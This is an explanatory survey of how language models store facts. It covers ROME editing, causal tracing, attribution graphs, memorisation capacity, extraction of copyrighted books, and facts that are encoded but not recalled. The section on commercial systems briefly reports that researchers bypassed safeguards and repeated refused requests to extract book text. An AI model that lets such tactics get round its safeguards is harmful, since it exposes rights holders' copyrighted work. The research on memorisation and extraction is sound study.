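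In the two-key example, the coefficients for Oasis are (3, 0) and the output is (6, 0), which favours Manchester. To move Oasis to Liverpool, we need an output of (0, 6). If we ignore C, the formula gives Λ = (−6, 6) ÷ 9, and the update changes v₁ from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and leaves v₂ unchanged. Oasis now gives (0, 6). The Beatles still give (0, 6) because their coefficient for v₁ was zero. But the obscure band used both values, so its output changes from (2.8, 1.2) to (0, 4), and the edit has moved it to Liverpool too. The purpose of C is to prevent this kind of damage, and a test of editing has to include similar subjects to detect it.

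Meng and colleagues built such a test, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements. The table shows how often the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new false answer than to the true one, first for the original wording and then for a rephrased prompt. It also shows how often the true answer still has the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. All three figures are percentages.

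| Model and method | Original wording | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, one layer trained on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, one layer trained on the new fact | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

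Ordinary training on the new statement also changed the model's answers about similar subjects, while ROME mostly left those answers alone. ROME worked best when applied in the middle layers at the last token of the name, as causal tracing had suggested. These results looked like strong evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stored its facts.

### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

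That argument compares averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For many of these facts, the strongest effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range normally edited. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

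Edits were not more successful at layers where the fact had a stronger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, edits were very slightly less successful for facts with a strong tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this to 94.8%.

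ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But high scores at nearly every layer are a problem for the overwriting theory, which predicts that edits will fail wherever the fact is absent. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

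Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. An edit at layer 6 that pushes the model strongly enough towards "Paris" could outweigh whatever layers 16 to 20 add about Seattle. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured. They explain that this would be surprising because earlier research had found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. That finding suggests that each layer relies on a particular kind of input from the ones below. Meng and colleagues had cited a different study, in which changing the order did little harm.

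Hochman and colleagues suggest that the vector at the name has to pass through several transformations before the model can extract the attribute from it. If so, editing the weights at any of these stages could change the answer, whether or not the fact is stored there. They patched activations rather than editing weights, so this is still a hypothesis.

Under either explanation, causal tracing still finds where the activations carry enough information to restore the answer, and it led researchers to the last token of the name, which is a good place to edit. But Hase and colleagues undermined the claim that a successful edit proves the fact was stored where the editors made the change.

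### What an edit leaves unchanged

A ROME edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris changes the sentence stating its location and paraphrases of that sentence. A careful editor making the same change in an encyclopaedia would also correct the tower's country, the local currency, and the list of landmarks in Seattle. Meng and colleagues report that edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits. This is unsurprising because the edit responds to coefficients that occur at the end of the words "Space Needle", and a question about Seattle's landmarks doesn't contain those words.

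Another reason the answer about the country may stay the same is that feed-forward layers may add "Seattle" and "United States" to the vector at the name as separate attributes, so changing one leaves the other in place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) cites a 2024 study of such ripple effects, which found that edits often fail to generalise to related queries.

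When an edit does affect other statements about a subject, those statements can be invented. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. These claims would suit a nineteenth-century doctor, so the edit did more than replace one word. But it did not give the model a consistent account of a world in which Curie was a doctor, and there was no such account for it to learn.

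### A two-step fact in an attribution graph

Tracing and editing both work on a link between one subject and one attribute, but many questions need two links. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for distinguishing these two possibilities in its Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the method traces the chain of intermediate steps from a prompt to a response.

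The researchers first train a substitute for the feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each feature reads the running vector at one layer and helps predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and later ones. *Paper of the Day* explains that, for a given prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. They also add error terms to make up the difference between the substitute and the original on that prompt.

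With all of this frozen, features affect each other linearly. Feature A contributes its value times a fixed number to feature B, and B's input is the sum of all the contributions it receives, including those from error terms and constants. If "Texas" has a value of 2 and the fixed number linking it to "say Austin" is 0.4 (invented figures), it contributes 0.8. The researchers calculate these contributions for every pair of active features, discard the weak ones and group features with similar meanings to produce an attribution graph.

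In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" contributed to features for "Texas". Features for "capital" and "state" contributed to a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and this group both contributed to features that promote the word "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used the two-step route and the direct route at the same time.

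A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the "Texas" features, the "Austin" features weakened, as the graph predicted. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for British Columbia produced "Victoria", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced those answers, so the model was using the state to get to the capital.

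The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest substitute on its own chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information about Texas reached the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas", which is one of the steps that an account of recall has to explain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

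### Does a fact have a location?

An attribution graph follows one prompt. If a fact has a location, different prompts about it should lead there. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with "knowledge neurons", the feed-forward neurons that a localisation method identifies as responsible for an answer. They put the same fact to a model in several wordings, found the neurons for each, and calculated

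consistency = neurons found for more than one wording ÷ all neurons found

If one wording leads to neurons a, b and c and another to c, d and e, the consistency is 1/5. In Llama 3 8B, three localisation methods all placed the same 77% of facts below the cutoff that Chen and colleagues chose, compared with 42% in GPT-2. A different cutoff would give a different percentage, but even the Llama facts above this one had an average consistency below 0.2, so most of the neurons found for them also depended on the wording.

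The localisation methods might be unreliable, so Chen and colleagues also erased neurons. In Llama 3 8B, they erased the neurons found for one wording of a fact and scored the effect on its other wordings out of 1. The score was 0.04 for the inconsistent facts and 0.30 for the consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score for the inconsistent facts to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The researchers concluded that knowledge neurons correspond to queries rather than facts, and that attention selects the neurons that suit the query, a view they call "query localization".

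Elhelo and colleagues compared tasks that differ in more than wording, such as answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging whether a statement is true. They first looked at when, during training, models learn to do each task with a given fact. Suppose a model can already answer multiple-choice questions in general and can name the capital of France when asked directly. If both tasks use the same stored fact, the model should also be able to pick Paris from a list. In 47.9% of such cases in OLMo 3 7B, and 50.3% in a 32B model, it could not yet do so reliably.

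The experimenters then searched the weights of trained models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered only for one fact in one task. In one test on countries' official languages, removing such a set lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by no more than 8%. Removal did less damage when the model reasoned in writing before answering. In a test with Gemma 2 9B, removing a fact's components for a task lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for other tasks, however, lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned first, as we would expect if reasoning draws on several routes to the fact.

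This doesn't mean that the model keeps a separate copy of the fact for each task. The search rewarded sets that affected only one task, so it would tend to miss shared components. To show that each set carried the fact, Elhelo and colleagues also copied its activations into a prompt with the name removed, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. But activations can contain information that other weights supplied earlier in the model, so the sets could be the last parts of separate routes that start from a common store. Elhelo and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say that other parameters may contribute to a fact.

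Hochman and colleagues mapped such routes layer by layer for 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for the smallest set of layers that the vector at the name must pass through for the model to answer. For "Angela Merkel", they fed the name's embedding straight into a later layer and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. If it answered "English", they tried skipping fewer layers.

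The routes averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and 79% of Qwen's routes skipped at least one layer. No single layer was enough for most facts. When Hochman and colleagues allowed routes to end later in the model, they found another working route for more than 80% of the facts in both models. These alternatives were longer and ran through deeper layers. It is not clear whether the models ever use them in normal operation. They might be spare capacity, or leftovers from training that only an intervention reveals.

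*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It looked for neurons that respond to a particular person or place however a prompt mentions it. The search covered 200 well-known names and found candidates in the early layers of all seven models tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, activating such a neuron at a meaningless placeholder could be enough for the model to answer questions about the person or place. Results were weaker in the other six models.

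The two sets of findings may both be right because they are about different steps of recall. A model could recognise Angela Merkel with a few neurons in an early layer and still need many layers to produce her mother tongue. On that view, only the recognition of the name has a specific location, in some models and for some famous names.

### What "stored in the weights" can mean

Some of these disputes arise because researchers use two tests of location that can disagree. If a model has two routes from "Oasis" to "Manchester", a test for the parts necessary to produce the answer may find nothing, because disabling one route leaves the other working. A test for the parts sufficient to produce it finds both routes. Neither result is mistaken, but there is no single answer to where the fact is in such a model.

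This evidence is consistent with the claim that the weights as a whole store the fact, whether in one layer or spread over twenty. But the results from rephrased prompts, reversed sentences and different tasks count against the weights containing something like a database record, which the model would use to answer every question about the fact and which one correction would fix.

More accurately, the weights make the model produce the fact in some range of circumstances. The claim includes that range, which can have odd gaps. For example, a model might name the city when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the city.

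## How much of its training text can a model store, and how much of it word for word?

A model has to fit everything it stores into a fixed number of weights, however it spreads each fact over its layers. Dividing the information it has stored by the number of weights gives its capacity in bits per parameter. Deciding what counts as stored is hard. If a model answers "What is 2^100?" with the correct 31-digit number, it may have memorised the answer or learned to multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues use this example in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) to argue that producing a text does not prove that a model has memorised it.

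### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Their method uses the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that text in about −log₂ p bits, for a reader who has the same model. A model that has stored something about a text therefore makes the compressed text shorter. To leave out what any good model would predict, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such data:

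memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

When the coder has both models, it uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. A reference model that can do arithmetic already gives the digits of 2^100 a probability close to 1, so almost none of that text counts as memorised. Suppose the reference model gives "Board" in the Oasis sentence a probability of 0.001 and the trained model gives it 0.5. Encoding the token takes about 10 bits with the reference model alone and 1 bit with both, so the trained model has memorised about 9 bits.

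The result depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data. If that model had learned about the Boardwalk gig from other texts and also gave "Board" a probability of 0.5, the memorised amount would be zero, even if the trained model had learned the fact from this sentence. This measure therefore tends to count a fact stated in many texts as generalisation, although most people would call it memorised.

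### Measuring capacity with random data

Random data removes the problem, because nothing in one sequence helps to predict another. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would encode the sequence in 64 bits, so it would have memorised 640 bits.

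They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on larger and larger sets of such sequences. Each model memorised small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount it memorised levelled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, enough for about 36,000 whole sequences. Across all designs, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter when the models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the size of each weight raised capacity by less than a tenth. The paper's overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

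The capacity figure comes from models of about 100 thousand to 20 million parameters, although the abstract mentions models of 500 thousand to 1.5 billion. The larger models were used to test a prediction, derived from that figure, of how well someone could tell from a passage's loss whether it was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted score for each model was 0.75 at one dataset size. The measured scores were 0.71 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.66 for one with 124 million. Predictions near 0.5 or 1 were closer to the measured scores. These results indirectly support the capacity estimate for the larger models.

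The training was also unusually repetitive. In a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, a model was trained on a set of 4 million sequences about 500 times over. Developers train large language models on most documents far fewer times, so the figure describes what the weights can hold after many repetitions.

### Why other studies report fewer bits

An often-cited estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, about 2 bits per parameter, comes from synthetic facts. It counts the information in the facts but not their wording, which the model also has to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) illustrates the size of a fact with the year an institution was founded, which takes about 9 bits to specify if there are about 500 possible years.

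*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.785 bits. Its two-layer transformers read short equations such as "5 / 7 =" and had to learn a randomly chosen answer to each. Only the answer counted, at about 7 bits per equation. The figure may be low partly because the model was scored on only one token per example instead of 64, though the models also differed in design.

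Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. Using random sequences like those of Morris and colleagues, they found that adapters on a model with 2.2 million parameters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained all of the model's weights. An adapter has to work through weights it cannot change, and how much it stores depends on which layers it is added to. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters each stored 3.06 bits per parameter on the feed-forward layers and 2.03 on the attention layers. This fits the view that feed-forward layers are the better place to store information, although the experiment used random tokens rather than facts.

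| What the model had to store | What counts | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences, training all weights | Every token | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Random sequences, training only an adapter | Every token | 2.0 to 3.4 per adapter parameter |
| Synthetic facts | The facts, not their wording | About 2 |
| Random answers to short equations | The answer only | About 0.8 |

Each of these figures measures storage of a different kind of material under different training, so they do not contradict one another. None of them measures how many bits a chat model uses to store its training texts.

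Real text also lets a model learn patterns instead of memorising. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, predictions of unseen text began to improve only once the data exceeded the model's capacity. One explanation is that a model has to share information between examples once it can no longer store them separately. In a version of Song and Ye's task with real arithmetic, however, small models learned the rule straight away even though they had room to memorise every answer. Memorising took these models longer than learning the rule, and it became much slower as the data approached capacity. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, memorising random answers takes about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half of it.

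### What 3.6 gigabytes can hold

Take a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one version of Llama 3 did. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

At about four bytes per token, the training text takes up roughly 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the text at only about 7 terabytes, which is still about 1,900 times the capacity. Their figure works out to less than half a byte per token, which would suit a well-compressed version of the text. If the capacity were spread evenly over the text, the weights would have one bit for every 520 tokens.

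So the model cannot contain a copy of all its training text, even in compressed form, but it could contain complete copies of some texts. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so at one byte per character, 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 13,000 such novels without compression. The weights must also encode grammar, facts and everything else, so the number it could actually store must be far lower, but capacity alone does not rule out thousands of books.

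The calculation extrapolates from models of up to 20 million parameters to one 400 times larger, with a newer design. A large error would change the number of novels the model could store, but its capacity would have to be a thousand times higher than calculated for it to store a copy of all its training text.

For large models, the evidence comes from testing their knowledge of facts and does not give a capacity in bits. Li, of the company Pine AI, tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,400 questions ranging from easy to very obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did not answer detectably more questions than older models of the same size, whereas small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests. We would expect this if obscure facts have to take up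 space in the weights and reasoning can be learned more compactly.

### Is a model a lossy compressed file?

A lossy compressed file, such as a JPEG photograph, saves space by discarding detail. Li similarly describes leading models as "compressed images of the expert discourse of their era". In copyright lawsuits, authors call the models giant copy machines, while companies say the models contain only statistical correlations, according to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

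Comparing a language model to a JPEG makes sense because predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task, and the model's weights are too small to keep everything. But a JPEG keeps a slightly blurred version of every part of the picture, while a language model can keep one book almost word for word and hardly any of the wording of another. A language model can also help compress texts it has never seen, because it has learned how people write, whereas a JPEG of one photograph doesn't help compress a different one.

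A decoder alone can recover an image from a JPEG, but recovering most texts from a model also requires information about which text to produce. At a loss of 2.5, the average in the Oasis example, someone would have to supply 3.6 bits per token, or 180 bits for a 50-token passage. If the model would produce the passage with a probability of 0.1%, they would have to supply only 10 bits. A model is therefore better described as a general predictor of text that also holds near-exact copies of a small, uneven selection of its training texts.

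### Extraction as a probability

Researchers find out what is in that selection by extraction. In the usual test, they take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 as a prompt, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. If the model always chooses its most probable token, it either reproduces the passage every time or never does. But chat systems usually draw their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one attempt and something else on the next.

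Cooper and colleagues therefore measure the probability of the continuation, following earlier work by Hayes and colleagues:

p = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

Each factor is the probability of the correct token after the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Nobody has to generate anything, since running the model once on the true passage gives all 50 probabilities. Even a model that gave every token a probability of 90% would produce the whole continuation only 0.5% of the time. If one attempt yields the passage with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then n attempts yield it at least once with probability

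1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.2% | 35.2% | 98.7% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Cooper and colleagues measured the value in the top row for a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* in the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, an open model that Meta released in 2023. At that value, the model would produce the quotation in fewer than three attempts on average. They count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A single user would rarely see a passage with a p of 0.1%, but if a million people gave a model the same prompt, about a thousand of them would see it.

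### Two hundred books in fourteen open models

Earlier studies mostly sampled passages at random and reported an average, which hides differences between books. Cooper and colleagues instead moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and calculated p at every step. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

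| Model | Book | Coverage at p of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
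| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on both books. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered 96.3% of the *Harry Potter* book, effectively all of *1984*, 49.1% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of *Beloved*. Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2%. Across random passages from Books3, its extraction rate was only about 0.6%. A company can therefore accurately quote a low average for a model in which an author can find a whole novel.

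Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could extract a whole book, *Harry Potter*, from Llama 3.1 70B in one go. High coverage in 50-token pieces does not guarantee this, because each piece was prompted with genuine text from the book. They started with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they added the next chapter's number. The model produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. They call this an extreme case and do not expect it for most of the other books.

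### Ruling out chance and common phrases

A language model writes plausible English, so it might produce some passages without having memorised them. To check, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on Llama models with four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most probable of about 62,000 windows had odds of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, even with prompts of up to 800 tokens.

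They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced passages in four small areas of the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had presumably memorised these from other sources. So a high probability is good evidence that a model memorised the words, but if the passage is widely quoted, it does not show that the model trained on the book.

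Average extraction rates also need to be compared with rates for unseen text. As Morris and colleagues enlarged their training set of web text, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it matched the share for unseen passages. At that point, generalisation explained all the successful extractions. Morris and colleagues had removed repeated passages from their data, whereas popular books appear on the web many times, which could explain why their result differs from the finding about *Harry Potter*.

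### The effects of repetition, model size and prompt length

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of repetition directly. They planted random eight-digit numbers in the training data for a small Qwen model's adapter, then trained the adapter on that data three times. Each number contained 26.4 bits of information. The last column of the table converts the average number of bits the model was still missing into rough odds.

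| Copies in the data | Times read | Bits stored | Odds of the right number in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

Each missing bit halves the chance that the model produces the number, so a moderate increase in storage can make a number that would never appear in practice appear within a few attempts. These results come from training on a narrow task after pretraining, and the number of readings needed during pretraining may be quite different. When Tan and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the model's own correct answers, the adapter stored none of the numbers, because the model never guessed them by chance.

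In the book study, the seven largest models all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many web pages repeat. But models can also memorise text that is not repeated. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a set of web text, and a small model trained on it still memorised some sequences, mostly ones with very rare tokens. Of the 20 sequences it memorised best, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English data.

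Larger models generally memorise more, as we would expect from their capacity. Llama 3.1 70B memorised most of Coates's book, while the 8-billion-parameter version memorised only parts of it. But models of similar size can also differ widely. Memorised passages covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models also memorised more than older ones of about the same size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices, such as whether developers remove duplicate texts.

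A longer prompt reveals more of what a model has memorised. For *Beloved*, extending the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage from 12.5% to nearly 80%. A longer prompt narrows down which text the model should continue, but it does not make all text extractable. Parts of Coates's book stayed below the threshold at every prompt length, and coverage of the 2025 novels stayed at zero apart from their copyright notices.

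### Books from commercial systems

With an open model, researchers can calculate the probability of every token. Companies usually offer their models only through a service that returns text, and train them to hold conversations and refuse some requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Some systems complied, while others did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

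Long outputs seldom match a book perfectly, so Ahmed and colleagues looked for stretches of matching words and joined neighbouring stretches separated by only a few differences. They then discarded any joined stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words that remain, in the right order, divided by the length of the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

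| System | Share of the book | Longest near-exact stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each system, so the table is not a ranking of how much the systems memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other combinations of book and system gave 10% or less, and for one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*, no system got past the opening test. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four systems' training data ended, and no system could continue it.

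GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote a scene with the book's characters, setting and events in different words. The model had clearly encoded something about the novel's opening that a test for exact wording cannot measure. Newer systems have since replaced all four, so the percentages describe models from 2025.

### When extraction fails

GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* past the end of the first chapter. A refusal reflects how a company has trained or filtered its system, and the weights may still contain the rest of the book. Ahmed and colleagues got further text from GPT-4.1 when they started from the openings of later chapters and repeated requests that it had refused. A chat model may also answer a prompt instead of continuing it, so the standard 50-token test can miss a passage that the model has memorised.

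Failure to extract a passage from an open model is more informative, because researchers can calculate the probability that the model will produce it, without refusals interfering. The result still applies only to the prompts and threshold they used. A researcher who tested *Beloved* only with 50-token prompts would have missed most of the text that longer prompts recover. The test also requires an exact match, so a continuation fails if a single word differs.

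A model can also hold much of the information in a passage with no realistic chance of producing it. Suppose that encoding a 50-token passage takes 180 bits with a good reference model, and that training on the passage has saved 100 of them. The remaining 80 bits mean that a random attempt has about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of producing the passage, so no feasible number of attempts would yield it. But the model's loss on the passage would be far lower than on a similar passage it had never seen, and a test based on loss could detect the difference. In some of their small models, Morris and colleagues could identify training passages with a score of 0.97 but could not extract any of them.

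## Why do models get facts wrong that they encode?

Facts, like passages, can be in a model's weights without appearing in its answers. Calderon and colleagues use "empty shelves" for facts that are missing from the weights, and "lost keys" for facts that are in the weights but that the model fails to recall when asked.

### Ten tasks for each fact

To tell the two cases apart, they took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten tasks for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the tasks recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. In one, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. These passages average a little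 over 100 words and never contain the answer.

Four more tasks are questions without a passage. Two "direct" questions give the band and ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday wording. Two "reverse" questions give the bassist and ask for the band. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. A model succeeds on a task if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. The two definitions are then:

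encoded = success on at least one of the two tasks with the passage

known = success on all four questions without the passage

The models did the encoding tasks without thinking, and answered the questions both with and without thinking. The combined results sort the facts into five "knowledge profiles". The table shows how the facts divide among these profiles for five of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
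|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

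Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98.1% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95.3%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. In the Gemma family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because an error counts as a recall failure only if the model encodes the fact.

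### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

Succeeding on at least one of two tasks is easier than answering all of four questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 93% chance of success on every task, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It would then count as encoding 1 − 0.07², or 99.5%, of the facts, but as knowing only 0.93⁴, or 75%. About a quarter of the facts would look like lost keys, encoded but not known, even though the passage made no difference.

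If GPT-5's results were independent and all tasks were equally hard, the same calculation would convert its encoding rate of 95.3% into a success rate of 78% per task, and only 38% of facts would count as known. GPT-5 knew about 62% without thinking, so its results can't be independent. Presumably, a model that gets one question about a fact right is more likely to get the others right too. This makes the artificial gap smaller than the calculation suggests, but the difference between 95% and 62% does not by itself show that answering questions is harder than completing the passage.

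The closest that Calderon and colleagues come to results for single questions is success on both wordings of a direct or reverse question. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. Since it answered all four for about 65%, we can work out the rest:

| Result for encoded facts, GPT-5 without thinking | Share |
|---|---|
| Succeeded in both directions | 65% |
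| Succeeded only on the direct questions | 18% |
| Succeeded only on the reverse questions | 9% |
| Succeeded in neither direction | 8% |

Most of GPT-5's lost keys are therefore facts that it could recall if asked in one direction but not the other. This is still a serious weakness, since a user may ask in the direction that fails, but it is much milder than being unable to recall a third of what the model encodes.

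One robustness check rules out a different worry, that the encoding rate depends on lucky guesses. When the researchers raised the pass mark from more than half of the answers to 99%, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. But changing the pass mark doesn't remove the difference between "any of two" and "all of four". A check on wording doesn't remove it either. In that check, 104 statistical tests found no significant difference in success between the two ways of asking, but two wordings can have the same success rate and still fail on different facts.

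A faulty question could also make a known fact look lost, since failing one question is enough for a fact to look that way. The researchers examined 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 of them. They found only 3 errors in a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, so faulty questions probably explain only a small part of the failures.

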